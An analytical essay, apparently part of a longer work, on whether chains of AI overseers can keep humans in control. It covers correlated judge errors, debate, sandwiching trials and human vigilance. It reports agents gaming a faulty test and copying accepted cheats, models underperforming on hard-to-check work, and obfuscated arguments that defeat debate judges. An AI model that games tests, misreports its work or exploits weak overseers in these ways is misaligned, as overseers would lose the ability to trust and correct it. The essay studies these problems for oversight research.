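These numbers are weak evidence about a human in charge of superintelligent agents. No human played the overseer, and the experiments ran in early 2025 with models no stronger than GPT-4o. The strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so even the 400-point estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The researchers also tested only single steps and multiplied the results, rather than testing a whole chain.

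The games are pessimistic in that the evader is always hostile. If only one new system in ten were hostile and overseers caught half of those, a step would fail 5 per cent of the time instead of 50. Nobody knows what the real proportion would be, and it could well rise with each enhancement.

### When overseers make the same mistakes

Language models often get the same questions wrong, so their failures aren't independent. This overlap makes a chain of them more reliable. If each of twenty levels fails 1 per cent of the time, the chain works 82 per cent of the time when failures are independent and 99 per cent when all the levels fail on the same occasions. Even if no two levels ever failed together, the chain would still work 80 per cent of the time.

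Shared mistakes do their damage where a chain relies on backup, such as a second overseer or a panel of reviewers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they do so separately at rates p₁ and p₂, they do so together at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. Checkers with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent would both miss 0.5 per cent of false claims if their errors were independent, and 5 per cent if the weaker checker shared all of the better one's errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers, which would give 2.1 per cent. In a chain of twenty levels with two such checkers at each, the probability that every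 level works falls from 90 per cent with independent errors to 65 per cent at this correlation. With the greatest possible overlap, it is 36 per cent.

The overlap in errors seems to grow with ability. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined one set of answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Both papers relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and neither showed that greater ability causes the similarity.

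Adding reviewers helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together they carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and at the measured correlation, no number of similar judges could match more than 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time.

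*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar figure for labelling products, with 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent ones. That panel still did better than any of its members, whereas Kohli's panel did no better than its best judge. Choosing overseers from different model families isn't a reliable solution either. Gorbett and colleagues found that doing so lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more.

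This is a problem for Bostrom's panels, especially if their members are copies of one mind. The majority votes in *AGI and Lock-in* can remove random drift, but not a mistake that every copy makes. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. They give two models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models label both claims true, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models label the true claim false and the false claim true, and a consistent overseer's mistakes will mostly be of that kind.

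### How far down an overseer must look

Bostrom left open whether each agent should also oversee agents below its direct subordinates. Doing so would give most agents a second overseer, but that overseer would have to judge them across a wider capability gap.

In the example with four steps and a 400-point advantage, the chain succeeded 52 per cent of the time. If each overseer also watched the agents two levels down, and its errors were independent of its subordinate's, the figure would rise to 76 per cent. Watching three levels down as well would raise it only to 80 per cent. If the more distant overseer missed everything the nearer one missed, the figure would stay at 52 per cent.

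Looking further cannot raise the total above 85 per cent, because the first system in the chain has only one overseer, who in Bostrom's design is the human. The link between the human and the first machine therefore deserves more care than any other, even though the capability gap there may be no larger than elsewhere.

### Cheating that spreads

Bostrom hoped that corrupted agents would be too few to spread their corruption through the system. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a similar idea in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions allowed agents to stop and explain the problem, but forbade code aimed at passing that particular test.

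When the agents worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of their members' work. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Some teams began cheating before they had any cheating to copy, apparently because they had read in their instructions that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

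Cheating can spread even when a reviewer catches nearly all of it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Multiplying the overseers' success rates would miss this problem, because those rates don't measure whether a rejected cheat leads other agents to cheat.

Vaid planted one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds when the honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12 per cent when they gave warnings. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning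 if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the record carried no label.

The habit mostly disappeared outside the conversation where it formed. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. This supports two of Bostrom's tools, restoring agents from clean copies and limiting what subordinates can see, although an overseer still has to see the work it checks.

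Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted one, so not every model has this weakness. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5, which suggests that the ranking of models depends on the task. The cheating spread between peers, but the experiments did not test whether it would spread from subordinates to their overseers over time.

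### How large a step and how long a trial

Small steps cause problems beyond the extra multiplication. Bostrom warned that subtle flaws could build up gradually and become apparent only when the system reaches superintelligence. A panel that notices only changes above a certain size will approve twenty changes just below it, which together may completely change the system's goals. Small steps also tend to make an overseer similar to the system it oversees. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge rated a much smaller model from its own family above a more accurate model from another developer.

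Trials take time, and the evidence needed grows quickly as the reliability standard rises. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than once in 2,000 occasions, an overseer would have to see it succeed about 6,000 times in a row. Those occasions would have to be independent and typical of the agent's future work, which is hard to arrange for an agent more capable than any before it. Longer trials also help less against deliberate deception than against unintended faults.

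A project that takes this time may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to address this. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow capability growth so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), one of them would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait in the meantime.

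The difference between 14 days and 60 or more fits Bostrom's worry about races, since a company that waits alone loses ground to competitors that don't. A law would make all the companies it covers wait, but not those beyond its reach. Waiting 60 to 90 days after each of twenty steps would add three to five years, which is long for a company but short for a project meant to keep humans in charge indefinitely.

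A waiting period limits how often new models arrive, but not how much more capable each one is than the last. If one model were far more capable than its predecessor, its overseers might spend the whole 90 days examining something they couldn't understand. The value of the wait depends on whether people have useful tests to run during it.

### Risk over fifty years

A chain that works today also has to go on working. If the risk of losing control is a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of lasting fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. Engels and colleagues express this as a half-life, the time after which the chance of still being in control has fallen to one half. If control can fail with probability p every τ years, the half-life is

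t = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

With a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one failure reaches one half after 69 years. If people had to rely on a twenty-level chain that fails 18 per cent of the time, and did so afresh for a new generation of machines every year, it would reach one half after about three and a half years. Waiting two years between generations would double that time, but the chain would survive no more generations than before. A delay makes each generation safer only if people use the extra time to improve the overseers or their tests.

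Given Shulman's thousandfold difference in speed, "1 per cent a year" could refer to calendar years or to years as the machines experience them. If it refers to machine years, the risk in each one would have to be about one in 100,000 to keep a 60 per cent chance over fifty calendar years. If a principal checked on the machines every morning, about 2.7 machine years would pass between checks.

Not all risks would necessarily speed up this much. Goal drift and plots among agents probably depend on how much thinking the agents do, so they could happen more often in a calendar year. Wars between states and power failures also depend on people and physical equipment, which would slow them down. The most capable machines might not run a thousand times faster, because developers often give up speed to get better answers.

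The assumption of constant risk matters just as much. If the risk began at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the chance of never losing control would be about 86 per cent. Institutions could last for millions of years, as *AGI and Lock-in* envisages, only if the risk fell in this way or was tiny from the start. In an inverse meritocracy, the gap between the human and the most capable machines widens with every enhancement, which raises the risk. For the risk to fall, the machines in between would have to improve at oversight faster than the machines below them improve at evading it.

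## How a weaker judge can check a stronger worker

A chain's overall success rate is the product of the success rates of its links, and at each link a judge has to assess work that it couldn't have produced. The human principal is normally in this position. People can sometimes judge work they couldn't do themselves, as when a diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty. How far such judgement extends depends on the type of work, and the conditions for it are best in mathematics.

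### Easier to check than to do

Suppose someone wants two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,023. A person who tries each prime number in turn, starting with 2, fails nineteen times before finding that 71 divides it exactly. Someone given the answer, 71 and 113, can check it with one multiplication, adding 71 × 100 (7,100) and 71 × 13 (923) to get 8,023.

As a number grows, factoring it becomes much harder than checking its factors. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two primes of 1,000 digits each. Finding them from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second. A judge who could never factor the number can therefore supervise a machine that can, without knowing how it found the factors or whether it is trustworthy.

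A much harder case arrived in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Roughly, it held that if such a map is reversible near every point, it is reversible as a whole. The precise condition is that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions and credited Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, with work leading to it. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to

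( u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy),  y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Anyone who can handle fractions can check half of the claim. For the input (0, 0, −1/4), u is 1 and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), u is −1/2. The first entry of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Both inputs give the same output, so nobody can tell from the output alone which input produced it.

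The other half is to confirm, with some calculus, that the determinant is constant. It equals −2. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called the whole check "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was harder, because more than a thousand coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

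Few results can be checked by working out a handful of fractions. A proof that something holds in every case can run to hundreds of pages, but people can use a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle to verify it. The prover writes every step in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle to check the new map in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement.

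A proof-checking kernel is probably the clearest working example of a less capable overseer with authority over a more capable worker. It has no mathematical insight, but it can reject a proof by the best mathematician alive. It can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted, which is why the Yang–Mills committee spent its effort on the theorem's statement.

### What most decisions lack

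In all these cases, people agreed on what would count as a right answer before they saw one. The evidence was short, or came in steps that a checker could verify one at a time. The checker was either arithmetic or a kernel, so the worker could not persuade it or wear it down.

The principal in Bostrom's chain has none of these advantages when deciding whether to approve the next enhancement. There is no agreed test for good motives. The evidence is months of behaviour, and the checkers are either people, or machines whose own motives are in question.

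A lot of technical work is easy to check in some respects and hard to check in others. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, whereas people can quickly check that it works. They can quickly see whether the photographs load, but not whether the site is secure, because they would have to consider everything an attacker might try. Formal methods can prove that a program meets a specification, but writing down exactly what "secure" means may take as much work as writing the program.

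### Why checking might not be easier

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth traces most of his long disagreement with fellow researcher Paul Christiano to whether checking work is generally easy. If it were, people could delegate almost anything, because they could always send bad work back. Wentworth doubts that it is, based on ordinary household goods. An office chair, for example, can feel fine in the shop and hurt its owner's back for years, and the owner may never suspect the chair. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a fault that buyers don't notice.

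In computing, checking work can be harder than doing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. The usual answer is that the judge should ask for a program that obviously stops and reject anything else. This is a good answer when the worker can do the job in a way the judge understands.

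Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, denies that a weaker judge can check a stronger worker on the jobs that matter most. He argues that a plan from a much more capable machine will rely on facts about the world that people don't know. If people can work out all the plan's effects in advance, the machine is weaker than they are in that field. As an example, he says someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold.

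That person could still stand in front of the machine and feel the cold. As Armstrong hoped, people can often judge a result when they can't judge a design. But judging results helps little if a bad one shows up only after the harm can't be undone. A machine might design a drug from a detailed grasp of biology that it can't explain, and a trial would miss side effects that take decades to appear. Yudkowsky also warns that some outputs fool the people meant to judge them.

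In the comments on *AGI Ruin*, one participant argued that proofs are easier to verify than to write, and that AI can help correct the errors people make as raters. The reply was that a flawed rater fails against a powerful search. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one candidate in a billion is a real solution, and the judge wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a million, an error rate that would be excellent for reviewing ordinary work. A machine that tries candidates at random and hands over whatever passes will deliver about a thousand bad solutions for every good one.

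A capable machine that is honestly trying to solve the problem will do far better than random search. But if its makers trained it by rewarding whatever the judge accepted, it learned to produce answers the judge accepts, including wrong ones.

### Leike's defence and what he has since conceded

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, has made the fullest case that a weaker judge can check a stronger worker. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022), he calls it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, buyers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers can assess staff in a small fraction of the time the work took.

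His most useful example is academic review. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes over 1,000 hours to write, and four reviewers spend a total of about twelve hours on it, or about one per cent of that time. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 per cent of the time. If both had chosen at random, accepting roughly a quarter of papers as the conference does, they would have agreed about 62 per cent of the time. The reviewers therefore did better than chance with far less effort than the papers took to write, but their agreement doesn't show that they were right, since both committees may be persuaded by the same mistake.

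Leike himself names exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than doing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Where buyers can't evaluate a product, as with nutritional supplements, the market often fills with poor ones, which is close to Wentworth's complaint. A malicious AI could plant a flaw in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If a reviewer can't safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

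Leike's defence works even if the principle sometimes fails. People need only build an AI that is good enough to help with research on making AI safe, then check that research and discard whatever they can't rigorously evaluate. If the AI writes a program that relies on some number being prime but can't give evidence that it is, they reject the program, even though the number may be prime. They lose some good work this way, but Leike thinks a safety project could tolerate that more easily than a company selling a product.

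By January 2026 he was more optimistic overall and more specific about the gap. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that fairly simple training had made recent models behave much better. But people can still read and understand what these models produce, which he calls doing alignment "on easy mode". Once they can't, improving a model would be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He also reports little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack a clear standard of success, although his team spent a good part of 2025 on them. His plan still relies on an automated researcher of roughly human ability, whose work human researchers could follow because it is in their own field.

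Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this plan could fail even if the machine is honest. Safety research includes many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, so the machine's results could contain errors that nobody catches. The research might then produce a convincing but badly misleading assurance that a new system is safe.

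Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a related problem, in which existing models seem barely to try on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual writing. This is one observer's impression, but the behavior is what we would expect if developers mostly reward work they can score.

The dispute therefore depends on how much of the work that keeps a chain safe is easy to check, like factoring, rather than hard to check, like choosing a chair. Leike's fallback of rejecting what nobody can evaluate is sound for a program or a proof. It is much less useful for deciding whether a new system is safe to trust, because the principal has to decide one way or the other and may have only fuzzy evidence.

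### Critics and assistants

Researchers have looked for ways to turn hard judgements into easier ones. The simplest is to give the judge a critic. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program but can judge fairly easily whether a possible bug is real when another model points it out.

An early OpenAI experiment with written summaries supports this. People who had a model's critiques found 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone, even though the task wasn't hard for them and the model wasn't better at it than they were. The researchers also tested whether models could detect flaws that their critiques left out. They compared how well a model could tell flawed answers from sound ones with how well its critiques revealed the flaws. Leike found the gap between the two surprisingly small, but it didn't shrink as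 the models grew.

A critic helps only with the flaws it finds, and critics similar to the worker tend to miss the same flaws the worker does. When a critic finds nothing, the judge can't easily tell whether the work is sound or has a well-hidden flaw.

Another approach, decomposition, splits the task until each piece is small enough for the judge. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary from a course on AI safety, illustrates it with a question in theoretical physics that a layperson couldn't answer in fifteen minutes. The layperson gets 100 assistants, who each have fifteen minutes to research part of the question and report back. If that isn't enough, each assistant gets 100 of their own. After two rounds, 10,101 people, each working for at most fifteen minutes, have done about 2,500 hours of work.

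In practice the assistants would be machines. A method called iterated amplification trains a model to do what the person and the assistants do together, uses copies of that model as the next assistants, and repeats the process. The result resembles nested oversight and likewise depends on every round going well.

Nobody knows how many tasks can be split up this way. OpenAI had a model summarise books by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries. Most of the results were good, but the method can miss the overall plot. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who pooled their analysis with help from strong players. The worrying tasks for an overseer are those where each piece is harmless on its own but the combination is dangerous.

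### Debate between two machines

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a third kind of help in 2018, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge and each tries to expose the weakest point in the other's case. The researchers hoped that lying in such a debate would be harder than refuting a lie.

A board game shows how debate might let a judge decide questions too large to examine in full. Suppose a game lasts twenty turns, with two possible moves at each turn. There are more than a million possible games, too many for a person to examine before saying who should win from the starting position. But if two perfect players play from that position, the judge only has to know the rules and watch one game of twenty moves. Similarly, in a debate, each debater chooses which of the other's claims to dispute, so the argument follows one path to a point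 small enough for the judge to settle.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single proposed solution can settle the problems in a class called NP, which includes factoring. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

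The debaters in that theorem have unlimited computing power, which real ones lack. Researchers later found that a dishonest debater could exploit this limit with an "obfuscated argument". Suppose the dishonest debater claims that Cook's product of two huge primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these assertions is false. The honest debater can learn from a quick statistical test that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't know which range to challenge.

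Leike replied that the honest side could explain the statistical test to the judge, who could accept it as evidence. This works for this example but not for every case like it, because a model might have reliable knowledge that it can't put into an argument.

Irving has since worked on repairs with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. In 2023 they designed debates that an honest side can win with a modest amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. In 2025 they addressed obfuscation with a debate in which one side breaks a claim into parts and the other only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, without identifying the false one. They proved that the honest side can then win with computing comparable to the opponent's, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Nobody has shown how often real questions meet that condition,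 and the theorems don't establish how well a human judge performs.

### Trials with human judges

These methods are meant for questions nobody can grade, but to test them, researchers have to know whether the judge was right. Sandwiching gets around this by using a task on which the AI is more capable than the judges but less capable than a group of experts. The judges supervise the AI using the method being tested, without consulting the experts, who then grade the results. If the judges reach the experts' answers, the method has worked for that gap in ability between the judges and the AI.

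Debate has done well in trials of this general design. In experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), human judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read in full. They were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had no help. These judges lacked information rather than ability. The debaters could quote the story, and the system confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges had a small checker they could trust.

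The single adviser was also a weak baseline, because the experimenters made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would have scored 50 per cent. A real AI system argues for the answer it favours and is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues therefore compared their methods with this kind of adviser in *Confirmation bias*. In 2025 they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any scalable oversight method had beaten this stronger baseline.

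In one study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Without help, they were right 55 per cent of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, whose own answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Before questioning it, half of them read the model's arguments for both answers. Afterwards the participants were right 71 per cent of the time, less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

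The published figures make it possible to see how they lost ground. Participants ended with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's was wrong, or 37.5 per cent. They also ended with the wrong one in about 18 per cent of the cases where the model was right. If A is the share of the adviser's answers that are right, d the rate at which a judge overrules wrong ones and f the rate at which the judge overrules right ones, overruling raises accuracy on two-choice questions only if

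d / f > A / (1 − A)

To do better than accepting every answer from an adviser that is right 75 per cent of the time, a judge has to be more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. These judges were about twice as likely. With an adviser that is right 98 per cent of the time, as GPT-6 Astra was on the physics calculations, a judge would have to be more than 49 times as likely.

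Catching one disastrous answer may be worth many false alarms, even if overall accuracy falls. But if the same judges reviewed 1,000 answers from an adviser that is right 98 per cent of the time, they would object to about 180, and only seven or eight of those objections would be justified. Someone would then have to work out which ones.

Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong but made no clear difference overall. Recchia and colleagues also looked at how people reached the right answer despite the model's wrong one. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a more capable model that stayed consistent.

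The second study gave people much more time. It paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about twenty minutes of online research per question. They saw GPT-4's answer first and knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received questions from GPT-4 meant to guide their research. The guided group scored 73 per cent and the others 74. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so both groups would have scored almost exactly the same by trusting its answers.

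After the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute this effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. An answer usually contains several true statements, and people who confirmed one of them may have taken it as support for the conclusion.

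Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that showing judges the machine's answer first pulls both good and bad judges towards the machine's accuracy. An overseer could avoid some of this by forming a view before seeing the machine's answer, at least on questions where people can still form one.

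Recchia and colleagues then reanalysed a sandwiching experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the factual questions, participants did worse when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. Much of the benefit may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

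### When the experts are wrong

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the machine, and in some fields they are becoming scarce. Ansari and colleagues examined 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written by specialists, on which GPT-5.6 Sol's answers had been marked wrong. The model had made a mistake in 8 cases and the automatic grader in 4. In the other 86, the question or its official answer was wrong. Removing the faulty questions raised the model's average score from 47 to 79 per cent. A sandwiching experiment that used the original answers would have marked judges wrong for agreeing with the model when it was right.

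Chandra and colleagues caught their specialists' mistakes because Astra gave different answers, which prompted them to look again. A machine's disagreement can therefore make its judges more accurate.

Comparing answers reveals a mistake only if the answers differ. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have rechecked them. The physicists could also settle each dispute by going through the calculation, which the judges of a fuzzy question can't do.

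### What the judge can see

A model's written reasoning gives a judge more to check than the answer alone, including more places where a contradiction might show. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that this source of evidence is shrinking, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that no other method can yet fully replace it. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier institute study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how the ability to audit AI systems, monitor them and investigate incidents is likely to change.

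The loss matters much more for some tasks than for others. Nobody needs to know how Claude Fable arrived at the Jacobian map, because the fractions come out the same however it was found, and a kernel checks a proof without any record of how the prover found it. But when a machine advises the principal that its successor is safe to enhance, the reasoning is a large part of the evidence. The principal can ask for an explanation afterwards, but the machine may then give an argument that sounds right to people rather than an account of how it reached its view.

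## Why attention falls when the machine is usually right

A principal who can judge the machines' work also has to keep checking it for years while almost nothing goes wrong. Psychologists have studied people doing this kind of monitoring since the Second World War, starting with radar operators and moving on to people who read X-rays, screen luggage or watch an autopilot. They use "vigilance" to mean the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long time. Vigilance can fail because the event hardly ever happens, because the machine has usually been right, or because the watch is long, and rest mainly helps with the last of these.

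### Two hours in front of a clock

British airborne radar operators looked for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, and the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his main results in 1948. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved round a plain white face, one step a second, and volunteers had to report when it skipped a step. This happened 12 times every 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps.

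Performance dropped after the first half-hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour watch. A half-hour break restored it fully. Some volunteers improved sharply after a telephone call an hour in urged them to try harder. Others watched a second display and were told in advance that an aircraft on it would enter a danger zone, where they should expect more signals, but this made no difference.

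*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, puts the drop at about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, followed by a slower decline. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports a strikingly similar curve in jumping spiders. But dolphins, which can sleep with half the brain at a time, kept detecting tones for at least five days.

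### What a falling catch rate means

A watcher who catches fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from harmless events, or merely less willing to report them. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes each event gives the watcher some evidence that something is wrong. Real signals give more evidence on average than harmless events, but the amounts overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence the watcher requires before reporting a signal. A higher criterion means fewer false alarms but also fewer hits, or real signals reported.

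Suppose a person reviews 10,000 actions by a machine, 10 of which are bad. The reviewer flags 90 per cent of the bad actions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones. That makes 9 real flags and about 500 false ones, so only about one flag in 57 is real. These rates also determine the reviewer's sensitivity, d′, if the evidence for good and bad actions follows two bell curves of equal width. The reviewer's threshold for flagging must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the average for good actions, so that 5 per cent exceed it, and 1.282 below the average for bad actions, so that 90 per cent do. Adding the two distances gives a d′ of about 2.93.

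After weeks of investigating false alarms, the reviewer demands stronger evidence before flagging an action, and wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the good ones. The criterion is now 2.576 standard deviations above the average for good actions and 0.35 below the average for bad ones. The reviewer therefore catches about 64 per cent of the bad actions, even though the reviewer's ability to tell good actions from bad has not declined.

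| | Lenient criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions wrongly flagged | about 500 | about 50 |
| Bad actions caught | 9 | 6.4 |
| Bad actions missed | 1 | 3.6 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1 in 57 | 1 in 9 |

Someone who saw only the flags would think that the reviewer had improved.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about how people change during a long watch. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers become stricter about what they report as a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that they become less able to tell signals from noise. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found this loss of sensitivity in most of them.

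However, the measure can mislead. Many watchers make almost no false alarms from the start. If they become stricter about what they report, their hits fall but their false alarms can hardly fall further, so the formula shows a loss of sensitivity. A watcher who looks away for a while and reports nothing can produce a similar result. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some of the reported losses are artefacts, but that it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

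### Boredom, effort and real work

There are two opposing explanations for the decline. One is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental effort. This is supported by evidence that the decline tends to be steeper in demanding tasks and after lost sleep. The other is that watching is dull, so people's thoughts drift elsewhere. Its supporters cite experiments in which people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, and better when the task was more engaging.

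*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to combine the two theories. In one study, performance fell under light and heavy mental load but held steady under moderate load, though this result doesn't always replicate. Another theory is that people have plenty of effort left but unconsciously weigh the value of carrying on against that of doing something else. Expectations may matter too. According to an analysis of 30 studies cited by Klein and Feltmate, people at first expect too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare signals are.

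Hancock, a critic of this research, argues that the decline occurs largely because experimenters make people keep watch under artificial laboratory conditions. The evidence from more realistic settings is mixed. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, studies of automated driving and military surveillance have found a decline, but a study of mammography found that readers' sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall over time. The decline may also be smaller when the task is more complex. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

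Reviewing the work of AI agents is more varied than watching a pointer, so a steep drop in attention in the first half-hour may be a principal's smallest problem. A principal can also end the shift and come back rested, but the bad actions will still be just as rare.

### Targets that hardly ever appear

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of luggage screening. People could look at each picture for as long as they liked. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

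Many experiments have since repeated this result. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one. The standardised difference was 1.8, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. People's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change.

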